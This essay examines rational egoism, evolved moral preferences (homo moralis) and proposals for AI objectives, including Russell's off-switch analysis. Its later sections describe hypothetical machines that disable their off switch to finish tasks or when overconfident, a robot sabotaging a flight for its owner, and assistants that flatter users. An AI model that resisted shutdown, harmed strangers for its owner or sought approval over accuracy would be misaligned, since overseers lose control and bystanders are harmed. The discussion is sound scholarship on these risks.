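Parfit did not think such cases refuted rational egoism. An egoist can accept that he would be better off as a man who keeps his promises, and can try to become one. But once the driver has rescued him, paying is still irrational by egoist standards. Parfit concluded that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. So whoever writes an agent's objective should distinguish the result she wants from the aim she gives the agent. If she wants the man in the desert to end up as well off as possible, she should not make his welfare his only aim.

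### Frank on anger and guilt

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions let people make believable promises and threats that a purely self-interested person could not. He called these "commitments", meaning that they bind a person's later choices. Sen used the word in a different sense.

In one of Frank's examples, a man owns a $200 briefcase that an acquaintance would like to steal. Going to court would cost the owner a day's work, worth $300. If he cared only about money, he would let the thief keep the briefcase, and a thief who knew this would take it. But if everyone knows that the owner loses his temper and would go to court anyway, the briefcase is safe and he never has to lose the $300. Guilt can make promises believable in the same way. Two people who would feel terrible about cheating each other can go into business together even if neither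 could catch the other cheating.

This works only if other people can anticipate the emotion. Frank pointed to signs such as blushing and the movement of facial muscles that few people can control at will. If anyone could easily fake these signs, they would soon be useless as evidence.

Frank expected honest people to coexist with dishonest ones. Suppose people play the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, and a cooperator can give up 0.25 of her payoff to find out for certain whether her partner will defect. If he will, she defects too and gets 1 instead of 0. Checking is worthwhile only if more than a quarter of the population are defectors. While defectors are that common, cooperators check, and defectors get only 1 from each encounter. Cooperators then do better than defectors, provided they make up at least an eighth of the population. Once defectors become rarer, cooperators stop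 checking, and defectors can get 5 from nearly everyone they meet. The population settles at about three quarters cooperators.

Real people can't be certain whether a partner will cooperate. In 1993 Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan reported that students who had talked for half an hour before a one-off prisoner's dilemma could predict better than chance who would defect, but they made many mistakes.

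### How well conditional cooperators must judge people

In *Morals by agreement* (1986), the Canadian philosopher David Gauthier worked out how many mistakes a cooperator can make and still come out ahead. He wanted to show that morality could be a rational constraint on pursuing one's own interest. He compared straightforward maximisers, who always do what is best for themselves given what they expect others to do, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate.

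Let *r* be the share of these conditional cooperators in the population, *p* the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that a defector exploits one of them. In all other cases both players defect and get 1.

A conditional cooperator gains 2 when she meets another and they recognise each other, and loses 1 when a defector fools her. On average she earns

1 + 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

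A defector gains 4 whenever he fools a conditional cooperator, so on average he earns

1 + 4*rq*

Conditional cooperation pays better if 2*rp* is greater than 4*rq* + (1 − *r*)*q*. Dividing both sides by 2*rq* gives

*p*/*q* > 2 + (1 − *r*)/(2*r*)

If half the population are conditional cooperators, they do better than defectors only if their chance of recognising each other (*p*) is more than 2.5 times their chance of falling for a defector (*q*). With a *p* of 0.8 and a *q* of 0.2, their average payoff is 1.7 and the defectors' is 1.4. If *q* rises to 0.4, they average 1.6 and defectors 1.8. When only a tenth of the population are conditional cooperators, *p* has to be more than 6.5 times *q*, so the first few need to be very good at telling cooperators from defectors. However common they become, *p* must be more than twice *q*.

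Someone could do even better by looking like a conditional cooperator and then defecting. If he fooled every conditional cooperator he met, his average payoff would be 1 + 4*r*, which no honest person could match. He would be a version of Hume's sensible knave who could hide his intentions. Gauthier replied that people are translucent, meaning that others can often, but not always, tell what they are like. Conditional cooperators also have a strong reason to get better at telling, and a would-be impostor has to allow for that.

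The reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for honesty depend on how well people lie, and impostors have a reason to practise too. If nobody can tell cooperators from impostors, conditional cooperators have to treat everyone alike. Then *p* and *q* are equal, and defection pays.

Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, examines two arguments about fully transparent people that Gauthier set against each other. According to the first, a straightforward maximiser does better whatever the others do, because she can cooperate or defect as it suits her. Gauthier rejected this because it treats the others' behaviour as fixed. If they can see that she is a straightforward maximiser, they will not cooperate with her, so she never gets the chance to exploit them.

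Gauthier also held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Parfit disagreed. A man might gain from being disposed to carry out every threat he makes, since people who knew this would give in to him. But if he threatens to blow up himself and a neighbour, and the neighbour doesn't give in, it is hard to believe that setting off the bomb is rational. In 2013 Gauthier stopped describing rational cooperators as constrained maximisers. None of this affects his payoff calculations. If conditional cooperators earn more, they can spread, whether or not each act of cooperation is rational.

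### Preferences that spread by what they earn

In 1992 Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari introduced a way of modelling how preferences spread. In their model, people choose according to their own objectives, which may include fairness or spite. Their choices determine their material payoffs, and preferences that lead to higher payoffs become more common through inheritance or imitation.

Which preferences spread depends on whether people can see each other's preferences. Suppose a responder in the ultimatum game dislikes inequality enough to refuse any share below a third. If proposers can see this, they offer her a third, while they offer a selfish responder a penny. Her dislike of inequality therefore earns her money, though she may never have to refuse an offer. If proposers can't see it, both responders get the same offers, and she loses money each time she refuses one.

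Bernheim and Stark argued that visible kindness can be a disadvantage because a selfish partner can exploit it. When people can see each other's preferences, the preferences that spread depend on the game, and purely selfish ones usually do not win. Efe Ok and Fernando Vega-Redondo showed in 2001, and Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya in 2007, that selfish preferences win when preferences are hidden and people meet at random.

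### Homo moralis

Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, kept types hidden but allowed like to meet like more often than chance would produce. They found that evolution then favours an agent with the utility function

*U*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ)π(*x*, *y*) + κπ(*x*, *x*)

Here *x* is what she does, *y* is what the other player does, and π is her material payoff. The first term contains the payoff she gets, and the second contains the payoff she would get if the other player also did *x*. The weight κ is her degree of morality. An agent with a κ of 0 is *homo economicus*. Alger and Weibull called an agent with a κ of 1 *homo kantiensis*, and the whole family *homo moralis*.

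In their model, people from a large population meet in pairs to play a game in which both have the same options and payoffs. Each player knows how common each type is but not which type she is facing. Suppose that a very small number of people of a new type appear. The rate σ at which like meets like is the chance that one of these newcomers meets another. It is 0 if people meet at random and 1 if they meet only their own type.

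The theorem has two parts. First, if *homo moralis* with κ = σ has a single best reply to her own type's behaviour, she is evolutionarily stable, which means that rare newcomers who behave differently earn less than she does. Second, if an established type has only one way of behaving in equilibrium, and *homo moralis* with κ = σ would not behave that way, then some new type can invade, provided that every kind of new type can arise.

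The reason is fairly simple. A newcomer who plays *x* among people who play *y* meets one of them with probability 1 − σ and one of her own kind with probability σ. Her average payoff is therefore

(1 − σ)π(*x*, *y*) + σπ(*x*, *x*)

This is the utility of *homo moralis* with σ in place of κ. When κ = σ, a population of *homo moralis* already does what would give a newcomer the highest payoff, so a newcomer who acts differently does worse.

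In the prisoner's dilemma, a rare cooperator among defectors earns 3σ on average, while the defectors earn 1, so cooperators spread if σ is above 1/3. A rare defector among cooperators earns 5(1 − σ) + σ, or 5 − 4σ, while the cooperators earn 3, so defectors can't spread if σ is above 1/2. Cooperators do well because they meet each other more often than defectors meet them. Unlike in Gauthier's account, they don't have to recognise anyone.

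In the working-paper version, Alger and Weibull (2012) calculated σ for several kinds of relationship. It is 1/2 between siblings if each child takes after one parent at random and the parents stay together, and 1/4 between half-siblings. If graduates learn their business values at school, σ between business partners is the chance that a graduate goes into business with a former schoolmate. Alger and Weibull therefore expected the same person to be quite moral with her family and quite selfish in a large anonymous market.

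They also predicted that payments and penalties would not weaken morality directly, because κ does not depend on the payoffs in the game. The Haifa day-care study seems to conflict with this prediction, unless the fine changed what parents expected the centres to do.

Another difficulty is that people are often decent to complete strangers, for whom σ should be close to 0. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020) raise this point in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*. They add that humans are better than other animals at working out what others want, whereas the theorem assumes that individuals cannot see what others want.

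Alger and Weibull took σ as given, but people also choose whom they deal with. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) studies this choice. The successful types prefer partners of their own kind and play efficiently with them, even when others cannot fully observe their type. They might treat each other very well, but the result gives no reason to expect kindness to outsiders.

### Moralists and altruists

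*Homo moralis* and an altruist can behave differently even if κ equals the altruist's sympathy weight λ. Suppose first that both must choose outright between cooperating and defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

If the other player defects, *homo moralis* values cooperating at 3κ, because her real payoff is 0 and she puts weight κ on the 3 she would get if both cooperated. She values defecting at 1, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/3. If the other player cooperates, she values cooperating at 3 and defecting at 5(1 − κ) + κ, so she cooperates if κ is above 1/2.

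For an altruist, the thresholds worked out earlier are a λ of 1/4 against a defector and 2/3 against a cooperator.

| Weight (κ or λ) | *Homo moralis* cooperates with | Altruist cooperates with |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Nobody | Nobody |
| 0.3 | Nobody | Defectors only |
| 0.4 | Defectors only | Defectors only |
| 0.6 | Everyone | Defectors only |
| 0.7 | Everyone | Everyone |

Neither the altruist nor *homo moralis* ever follows the rule of cooperating only with cooperators, which Gauthier's constrained maximisers follow and Sen's assurance ranking requires. But *homo moralis* cooperates only with defectors over a much narrower range of weights. She is also more willing than the altruist to cooperate with someone who will probably cooperate, and less willing with someone who will probably defect. If the other person is equally likely to cooperate or defect, each agent cooperates when its weight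 is above 3/7.

The result above doesn't show that evolution has produced Kantians and not altruists, because the difference largely disappears if players can also cooperate with some probability, and the theorem requires a continuous range of strategies like this. Suppose that σ, κ and λ are all 0.6. A *homo moralis* who considers only outright cooperation and outright defection always cooperates, and each member of a population like her earns 3. A newcomer who cooperates at random five times in six averages about 3.02, because she sometimes exploits the established cooperators. To keep the newcomer out, *homo moralis* has to ask what would happen if both players randomised as she does. She then cooperates 87.5% of the time, and no newcomer can do better. Altruists with a λ of 0.6 also have an equilibrium in which they cooperate 87.5% of the time.

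Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2023), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists II*, found this pattern more generally. In their main example, whenever *homo moralis* and altruists behaved differently, the altruists earned more. When they redefined *homo moralis* so that nobody could invade, every equilibrium among moralists was also an equilibrium among altruists with the same weight. They also found a loophole in Alger and Weibull's definition of stability, which counts a type as stable if the game has no equilibrium. Their 2020 paper gives a counterexample to the theorem, but they call the problem relatively minor and repair the theorem by restricting which newcomers can appear.

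So the theorem still gives a good reason to expect some limit on self-interest wherever people tend to interact with others like themselves and one person's payoff depends on what another does. But it gives very little reason to think that people ask themselves Kant's question instead of caring about each other. To find out whether they do, researchers have to observe them in games where the two motives lead to different choices.

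### Measuring κ in people

*Estimating social preferences and Kantian morality in strategic interactions* (Van Leeuwen and Alger, 2024) reports an experiment at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. The 136 subjects played 18 two-player games: six sequential prisoner's dilemmas, six small trust games and six small ultimatum games. They said what they would do as first mover and as second mover, and what they thought others would do. A draw then decided each subject's role.

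Because subjects might have either role, each could ask what would happen if she played against someone with the same plan for both roles. In one of the trust games, the first mover can leave each player with 30 or invest. If she invests, the second mover can give back, leaving each with 70, or take 90 and leave her with 10. In another version, giving back leaves each with only 50.

Suppose a subject expects others to keep the money, but would give it back herself. If she cares only about how she and the other player will actually end up, she should make the same choice whether giving back would leave each of them with 50 or 70, since she doesn't expect to get either amount. But the amount matters to *homo moralis*. With a κ of 0.25 and no dislike of being behind, the subject invests if it is 70 but not if it is 50.

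In the 2023 working paper, van Leeuwen and Alger gave each subject a utility function with three weights: α for dislike of being behind, β for dislike of being ahead, and κ. They excluded 24 subjects whose estimated weights were implausibly large. Treating the remaining 112 as a single average person, they estimated α at about 0.16, β at 0.24 and κ at 0.10.

A κ of 0.10 is far below 1/3, so it would not by itself make anyone cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but it can lead someone who also dislikes being ahead to cooperate with a cooperator. When van Leeuwen and Alger divided the subjects into two types, the larger type, about 62% of subjects, had an α of 0.12, a β of 0.35 and a κ of 0.10. Against a cooperator, such a person gets 3 from cooperating and 2.85 from defecting. With the same α and β but a κ of 0, she would get 3.25 from defecting. She defects against a defector, so this mixture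 of motives produces the conditional cooperation that neither κ nor λ could produce alone.

The other type had a β of about 0 and the same κ of 0.10. No purely selfish group emerged. At the individual level, however, pure self-interest best described 21 of the 112 subjects by a criterion that penalises extra parameters, and the best description included κ for only 21 others.

The estimates also depend on how much people are assumed to value extra money. When van Leeuwen and Alger assumed logarithmic utility, which fitted the choices better, κ doubled to 0.20 and β fell to about zero. People who split money evenly in the ultimatum game may dislike being ahead, or they may be avoiding the risk of a refusal.

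Adding κ improved the fit to choices the researchers had already used, but barely improved predictions of new ones. The researchers estimated each person's weights from 17 games and used them to predict her choices in the eighteenth. The predictions were right 55.2% of the time with only α and β, 55.5% with κ as well, and 48.8% with pure self-interest. When the researchers assumed that subjects were risk-averse, κ helped noticeably more in the models with one or two types.

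This is decent evidence that something besides α and β affects people's choices, and that it behaves roughly like κ. It doesn't test the evolutionary theory, because nobody measured how often these students meet people like themselves. *Homo moralis* also doesn't fit some of the older experiments well. *From Outcome-Based to Language-Based Preferences* (2022) points out that if π is simply money, the preferences of *Homo moralis* depend only on outcomes. The model then can't explain why people choose differently when the same outcomes are described differently.

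### Would Kant recognise κ?

Kant's categorical imperative requires people to act only on principles that they could will to be universal laws. Alger and Weibull present *homo kantiensis* as an application of this rule because she always chooses what would give the highest payoff if everyone chose it.

*Homo moralis* gives some weight, κ, to an imagined case in which others act as she does. She needn't believe that anyone will follow her example. *Doing the right thing (or not) in a lemons-like situation* (2024) notes that κ has much the same effect as magical thinking, the false belief that one's own choice changes the other player's. But *homo moralis* has no false beliefs. *Moral Consumers and the Environment* (2026) extends this to large groups. A consumer with a κ of 0.1 evaluates a purchase as if each of the other consumers had a one in ten chance of switching to her way of buying.

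Kant would recognise the question "What if everyone did that?", but probably not the way *homo moralis* answers it, which is to consider how much she would get. One of Kant's examples is a man who borrows money by promising to repay it, knowing that he will not. Kant argued that if everyone did this, nobody would believe such promises any more, so the man could not consistently will that everyone make them. His objection was not that people would be poorer.

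Kant also did not think of duty as something to weigh against profit. A person with a κ of 0.10 puts nine times as much weight on her actual payoff as on the imagined one. At any κ below 1, she will do what she would not want others to do if her actual payoff is high enough.

Even *homo kantiensis* can leave both people worse off than a selfish person would. Alger and Weibull discuss a game suggested by the economist Ariel Rubinstein, which could describe two people arriving at a door. If both walk ahead, they collide and get 0.5 each. If only one holds the door, he gets 1 and the other gets 2. If both hold it, nobody goes through and both get nothing. Suppose a visitor comes to a country where everyone always walks ahead. A selfish visitor holds the door, because 1 is better than 0.5. *Homo kantiensis* holds it 40% of the time, because that would be best if everyone did the same. On average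 she gets 0.7 and the person she meets gets 1.1, compared with 1 and 2 if she had been selfish.

A Kantian could reasonably reply that the maxim of *homo kantiensis* was badly chosen, since everyone could also follow the principle "Hold the door when the other person won't." She can't adopt that principle in this game because both people choose at once and her strategy can only be a fixed chance of holding the door. If a coin toss decided who should go first, she could plan for both results, and two people like her could average 1.5 each instead of 0.9.

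## Self-interest and sympathy in proposals for machine objectives

*Homo moralis*, Becker's altruist and Fehr and Schmidt's fair-minded player all give some weight to their own payoff, because economists built them to describe people, who have interests of their own. A machine's designer can leave that weight out, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed in *Human Compatible* (2019).

### A machine with no interests of its own

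Russell argues against what he calls the standard model of artificial intelligence (AI), in which a designer writes down a fixed objective and the machine pursues it. Russell (2022) notes in *If We Succeed* that economists work in the same way when they maximise a person's utility or a group's welfare. But designers forget to mention things they care about. A self-driving car told to reach the airport as fast as possible will do 180 miles an hour. If the designer adds the speed limit, the car will accelerate and brake as hard as it can and swerve through the traffic.

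Russell proposed three principles for designing intelligent machines. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is what people do. He calls such a machine purely altruistic because it attaches no value to its own well-being or existence.

This goes further than any sympathy weight, because even an agent with a λ of 1 counts its own utility, and Russell's machine has no utility of its own. It therefore can't face Sidgwick's conflict between one's own happiness and everyone's, but it still has to deal with conflicts between different people's happiness.

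The machine is supposed to learn people's preferences without adopting them. Russell imagines it watching an official who takes bribes because his salary won't pay for his children's education. The machine should conclude that he badly wants his children educated, and look for a way to help him that doesn't hurt anyone else.

### Why it might still protect itself

An agent may protect itself without caring about itself. Suppose a machine's only objective is to fetch coffee, for which it scores 10 points, and there is a 20% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. Its expected score is 8. If it can disable the switch for a loss of 1 point, its expected score rises to 9, so it does. The objective doesn't include survival, but the machine can't fetch coffee when it is off. For the same reason, it may try to get money without being greedy, since money is useful for almost any purpose.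 Russell concludes that Isaac Asimov's fictional law requiring robots to protect themselves is unnecessary, and that a built-in preference for survival would give the machine a reason to act against people's interests.

Removing self-interest from the objective therefore isn't enough to make a machine accept being switched off. Russell relies on the second principle, uncertainty, for that. Suppose the machine estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to its owner, Harriet, and a 20% chance of being worth −20. If it disables the switch and goes ahead, she gains 4 on average. If it leaves the switch alone and she knows whether the plan is bad, she stops it when it is and gains 8 on average. A machine whose only objective is to satisfy Harriet's preferences will therefore leave the switch alone.

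This depends on Harriet knowing better than the machine. Suppose the machine is 99% sure that the plan is good, and that she makes the wrong decision 5% of the time. Going ahead is now worth 9.7 to her on average, while leaving the decision to her is worth about 9.4, so the machine would disable the switch for her sake. She benefits if its confidence is justified, but if it has misunderstood what she wants, she has lost her chance to correct it.

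Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, agree with Russell that uncertainty matters but object that he doesn't make clear what kind the machine needs. They want a machine to consider which ends are good as well as which ends people have, since people sometimes want things that aren't worth wanting. They think this would also explain why the machine should remain uncertain. That may be right, but a machine that judges ends for itself could also become confident that its owner's ends are bad, which would give it a new reason to disable its off switch.

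### What developers tell their assistants

Companies that make AI assistants now publish documents describing how those assistants should behave. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) consists mostly of direct instructions to the company's models. The October 2025 version has a section that tells an assistant not to pursue extra goals as ends in themselves, such as self-preservation, evading shutdown or accumulating resources. OpenAI also applies this section to itself, describing it in *Our approach to the Model Spec* as a commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit and not for revenue.

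Because the coffee machine protects itself only to do its task, it would not violate a ban on pursuing self-preservation as an end in itself. A developer therefore also needs rules about conduct, such as OpenAI's instruction that an assistant should stay within an agreed scope when it works on its own.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, is further from Russell's position. It leaves open whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and says that Anthropic cares about Claude's welfare and that Claude should not be self-effacing or value obedience for its own sake. But it also tells Claude to give very high priority to not undermining human oversight, which includes not resisting shutdown or retraining. Anthropic thus allows that Claude may have interests but restricts what it may do to protect them, much as Smith allowed his runner to want to win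 but not to trip a rival.

Both documents describe what a developer wants. A developer that trains a model on such a document still has to check whether the model follows it.

### Loyalty to one owner

Anyone designing a machine to serve human preferences must decide whose preferences it should serve. The simplest answer is to serve its owner. In one of Russell's examples, a robot called Robbie works for Harriet, who has arranged to meet the secretary-general of the UN on the evening of her wedding anniversary. Robbie solves the problem by interfering with a computer to delay the secretary-general's plane.

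Robbie is entirely unselfish, but everyone except Harriet would be better off if he were less devoted to her. He resembles the woman in the earlier example of Wicksteed's non-tuism, who haggles over every pound on behalf of her brother's children, but she has scruples of her own. Robbie has none, so if Harriet doesn't care about other people, he will steal for her whenever he can get away with it.

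One could make Harriet legally liable for whatever Robbie does, as an owner is for a dog. Russell answers that Robbie would then take care not to be caught, like Hume's sensible knave but with better technical skills. Even if he broke no laws, he would cut in line at the supermarket and walk past a man having a heart attack so that Harriet's ice cream didn't melt. Legislators would have to keep passing laws to close the loopholes he found. People leave many loopholes alone because they understand the moral point of a law or aren't clever enough to find a way around it.

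At the other extreme, Robbie could care equally about everyone. When Harriet comes home hungry after a long day, he would tell her to make her own dinner because people in Somalia need him more. Russell calls this the Somalia problem. Nobody would buy such a robot, so it wouldn't help anyone. Russell suggests that Robbie may need to give Harriet, his owner, some extra weight, perhaps depending on how much she paid.

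A single weight on strangers' interests may not be enough to make Robbie act acceptably in every case. Suppose having Robbie cook dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, while his help is worth 1,000 to someone in Somalia. He stays to cook only if he gives strangers less than a thousandth of the weight he gives her. Now suppose that delaying a plane would save her anniversary dinner, also worth 1 to her, but make each of 200 passengers worse off by 1. He refrains from delaying it only if he gives strangers more than a two-hundredth of her weight. Any weight low enough to make him stay and cook is therefore also low enough to make him delay the plane.

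Most people would want Robbie to cook the dinner and leave the plane alone. Smith's distinction between justice and kindness allows this, since Robbie may put Harriet first in deciding whom to help but may not injure others for her sake. Russell thinks a machine should follow moral rules only because doing so has good consequences. He could defend a rule against injuring others on that basis, since people would hardly tolerate millions of robots that injured strangers for their owners. On either view, Robbie needs a rule about how he treats people as well as a weight on their welfare.

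### Preferences about other people

People may have preferences about how others fare. Russell considers two people, Alice and Bob. Each one's overall utility is their own well-being plus a "caring factor" times the other's well-being. These factors are Edgeworth's coefficients of sympathy, except that Russell allows them to be negative. Russell's robot, Robbie, maximises the sum of the two overall utilities. It therefore counts Alice's well-being once in her own utility and again, multiplied by Bob's caring factor, in his.

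Suppose that Robbie has £100 to divide, and well-being is the logarithm of what each person gets.

| Alice's caring factor for Bob | Bob's caring factor for Alice | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | £50 | £50 |
| 0 | 0.5 | £60 | £40 |
| −0.5 | 0 | £66.70 | £33.30 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | £75 | £25 |

In the second row, Bob gets less than Alice because he is nicer. Russell admits that this may look grossly unfair, but says that Bob would be content and would resist any transfer from Alice to himself. This contradicts Russell's own formula, under which Bob would most like to keep £66.70 and so would gladly take some of Alice's £60. Whenever Robbie divides money this way between a kind person and a selfish one, the kind person wants more. At the best division, moving a penny from Alice to Bob leaves the total that Robbie maximizes unchanged, so if Alice loses by the transfer, Bob must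 gain. If Bob knew how Robbie worked, he would have a reason to hide his kindness.

In the third row, Bob loses £16.70 only because Alice wishes him ill. If her caring factor fell below −1, Robbie would try to make Bob worse off even if this did not improve Alice's well-being. Russell follows Harsanyi in wanting the machine to ignore such malice. Ignoring it would restore the equal split.

Envy and pride are harder to deal with. If Bob is unhappy because Alice has more than he does, he gains when she loses, just as a sadist would. Russell recalls a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a Bangladeshi farmer who lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children. Russell's slides, published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), list pride and envy with sadism as preferences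 to "zero out". In the book he is more hesitant, because pride and envy are so common and may be essential to self-esteem.

The envy is also hard to identify, which makes it hard to remove. Suppose one Alice cares about Bob with a weight of 0.5, but also loses 0.25 for each unit by which his well-being exceeds hers. Another Alice cares about him with a weight of 0.2 and feels no envy. When Bob is ahead, both make the same choices, because the first Alice's envy cancels part of her concern. With the envy removed, Robbie should use 0.5 for the first Alice and 0.2 for the second, but he can't tell them apart from these choices. Such mixtures of concern and envy are common. A reader's comment on the LessWrong post *Social drives 1* gives the example of someone who likes a friend but may still feel a stab of envy when she wins an award.

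Ignoring envy could also mean ignoring complaints about unfairness. Fehr and Schmidt's responder, who refuses low offers, would count as envious under Russell's formula. A machine that discounted her refusal would side with the person who made the low offer.

### Social preferences as rewards

Other researchers kept the agent's own payoff and added social preferences to it. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to act in ways that earn more. In 2018 Edward Hughes and colleagues, most of them at the company DeepMind, gave such programs a version of Fehr and Schmidt's utility function. At each moment, agent *i* received

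*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − α × average of max(*e*ⱼ − *e*ᵢ, 0) − β × average of max(*e*ᵢ − *e*ⱼ, 0)

Here *r*ᵢ is the agent's reward from the game at that moment, and the averages are over the other agents. The *e*s are running totals of rewards in which older rewards count for progressively less. Without them, the guilt term would apply only at the instant an agent scored.

The running totals give even a small β a large effect. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 while the others receive nothing, and its total fades by a tenth at each step. The guilt penalty is β at the first step, 0.9β at the next, 0.81β after that, and 10β altogether. With a β of 0.05, the penalty cancels half the reward. These weights therefore can't be compared directly with those that Fehr and Schmidt chose for people.

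The researchers tested groups of five agents in two simple video games. In Cleanup, the agents collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a river, and no agent can collect apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more apples are nearby, so the agents ruin the orchard if they pick too many. In both games, an agent can also give up some of its own reward to fine another.

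Selfish learners did badly in both Cleanup and Harvest. In Cleanup, agents that disliked being ahead learned to clean and collected more apples as a group, but a dislike of being behind didn't help. In Harvest, agents that disliked being behind helped most, because they fined those that took too much. One such agent in a group of five was enough to produce a large improvement.

Selfish agents do poorly in Cleanup partly because the benefit of cleaning comes later and goes to everyone, so an agent has trouble learning that cleaning was worthwhile. Guilt immediately lowers an agent's reward when it collects apples while others clean. Hughes and his colleagues used this altered reward for training but judged the groups by the apples they collected. They gave the agents one aim to achieve a different result, as Parfit's argument about self-interest recommends.

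In 2020 Kevin McKee and colleagues, also at DeepMind, varied the social preferences within a group. They borrowed a measure called social value orientation from psychology, which describes how a person likes to divide rewards as an angle. The angle is 0° if all the reward goes to the agent, 90° if all of it goes to the others, and 45° if the agent gets as much as the others' average. Each agent had a target angle θ* and received

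*u* = *r* − *w*|θ* − θ|

where θ is the actual angle and *w* is how much the agent cares about missing its target. If an agent gets 6 and the others average 2, θ is about 18°, so an agent with a target of 45° misses it by 27°.

They trained agents in Cleanup and a version of Harvest. Agents with different targets behaved differently, and agents trained in mixed groups tended to learn more widely useful strategies than agents trained with others like themselves. But the formula rewards a ratio, whether or not it improves anyone's welfare. The agent in the example could reach its target by throwing away 4 of its 6, which would help nobody, and it would do this if *w* were above about 0.15 per degree.

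DeepMind researchers then tested whether social behaviour learned in one group carried over to others. In 2021 they released Melting Pot, a collection of more than 80 test scenarios in which agents meet unfamiliar partners. In 2022 McKee and colleagues had 501 people play a two-player game with agents of several kinds. People's impressions of an agent's warmth and competence predicted better than their scores whether they wanted to play with it again. More recently, researchers have given similar rewards to language models.

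In these games, the designers know exactly how many points each agent has, and a point is worth the same to everyone. A real assistant can't directly observe how much its help is worth to Harriet or how much a delay harms a passenger, so it would have to estimate both and put them on a common scale.

### A machine as impartial spectator

A machine could judge conduct, as Smith's impartial spectator does, instead of adding up welfare. Tomczak (2023), in *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator*, starts from three objections to Smith: a person's imagined spectator shares the biases of her society, she has no clear procedure for questioning him, and she can't tell whether his verdict is justified.

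An AI system trained on a much wider range of circumstances than one person could experience might help with the first objection. It might also help with the second, because people at least know how to ask a machine a question. Tomczak doubts that such a system could overcome the third. Even if it fully explained its answer, someone whose conscience disagreed with it would have no independent way to decide which was right. He also worries that a system trained only on material from our own society would repeat and reinforce our prejudices, and that it couldn't sympathise without understanding emotions. He therefore wants it to supplement a person's conscience and leave her responsible for the decision.

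Tomczak thinks people who recognise their own biases would at least be inclined to ask for such advice. But many who most need it might not ask, just as many dictators in Dana, Weber and Kuang's experiment chose not to find out how their choice would affect the other person. A machine spectator might do more good if it brought up awkward facts without being asked.

Cosmos Institute's *The Artificial Spectator* objects that the spectator has to stay inside the person. On its reading of Smith, people develop a conscience by repeatedly imagining how others see them. Someone who asks a chatbot for a moral verdict skips that effort, which the essay compares to having someone else go to the gym for you. The writer is happy to ask an AI system why the ocean is salty, but when his child asks why she can't take a toy from a friend who has two, he thinks they both learn from his clumsy attempt to explain.

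The essay offers examples but no measurements of people losing the ability to judge for themselves. Its argument is stronger against asking a machine for verdicts than against asking it for facts or other points of view. A machine that tells Harriet how the passengers on a delayed plane are likely to feel still leaves her to decide what to do.

The essay's warning about flattery is harder to answer. Smith thought that strangers calm us more than friends do, because we expect less sympathy from them and so make more effort to control ourselves. An assistant that agrees with whoever is using it would calm them less than a friend would. Developers who train assistants to give answers people approve of also rely on the opinions of actual spectators, who may be biased or badly informed. Smith's sensible person wants to deserve approval as well as get it, but a reward for getting approval doesn't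 distinguish between the two.

### Norms in place of preferences

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) question whether a machine should maximise the satisfaction of preferences at all. AI alignment is the attempt to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that most researchers in the field accept at least two of four claims: that people roughly maximise a utility function, that rational agents should maximise expected utility, that a machine serving one person should maximise the satisfaction of her preferences, and that a machine serving many people should do the same for their combined preferences.

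Their criticism of the first claim is a problem for Russell's third principle too. Machines that learn preferences from behaviour commonly assume that people choose better options more often but make mistakes. The chance that someone chooses option *c* is then proportional to

exp(*b* × *U*(*c*))

where *U*(*c*) is the expected utility of the option and *b* measures how rational she is. If *b* is 0, she chooses at random. If *b* is 1, she chooses an option worth 1 more than the only alternative 73% of the time, and if *b* is 3, she does so 95% of the time.

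But the formula gives the same probabilities if both *b* and *U* change sign. Someone who usually chooses tea over coffee may like tea and be fairly rational, or she may hate tea and be systematically bad at getting what she wants. We can't tell which is true from her choices alone. The first explanation is more plausible, but only because of an assumption about people that the machine's designer has to supply.

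Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, add Sen's objection that people's choices are a poor measure of what benefits them. Someone may put her career before her family out of ambition or under pressure from others, and a ranking of her choices is the same in both cases. Someone who scrolls through social media for three hours may have wanted to feel close to her friends, but the company records engagement, its managers report active users, and its investors see revenue, so all of them can say they are giving people what they choose.

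Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a machine follow norms suited to its role, such as those of a good assistant. This offers an answer to the Somalia problem. We don't expect a machine assistant or a human secretary to leave for Somalia, but we expect both to refuse to sabotage a plane. A role can specify whom Robbie should help and what he may not do to anyone else, which no single weight could do in the earlier example.

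They draw on contract theories of morality to decide what the norms should be. On these theories, a norm is justified if the people who have to live with it could agree to it despite their different interests. A contract theorist doesn't need Harsanyi's separate exclusion of malice, because people have no reason to accept a norm that lets others beat them for enjoyment.

There are usually many norms that negotiators could agree on, as in Edgeworth's bargaining model, and those who lose little if the talks fail can hold out for the ones that suit them. To choose among these norms, or to correct for unequal bargaining power, the negotiators also need some idea of what is fair.

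### Would a richer utility function be enough?

A defender of utility functions could reply that the function can include all this. Hausman made much the same argument against Sen. Robbie's function could subtract a large amount for sabotaging a plane and nothing for staying away from Somalia. It could also ignore choices people make when they are addicted or badly informed, or give more weight to the preferences they wish they had.

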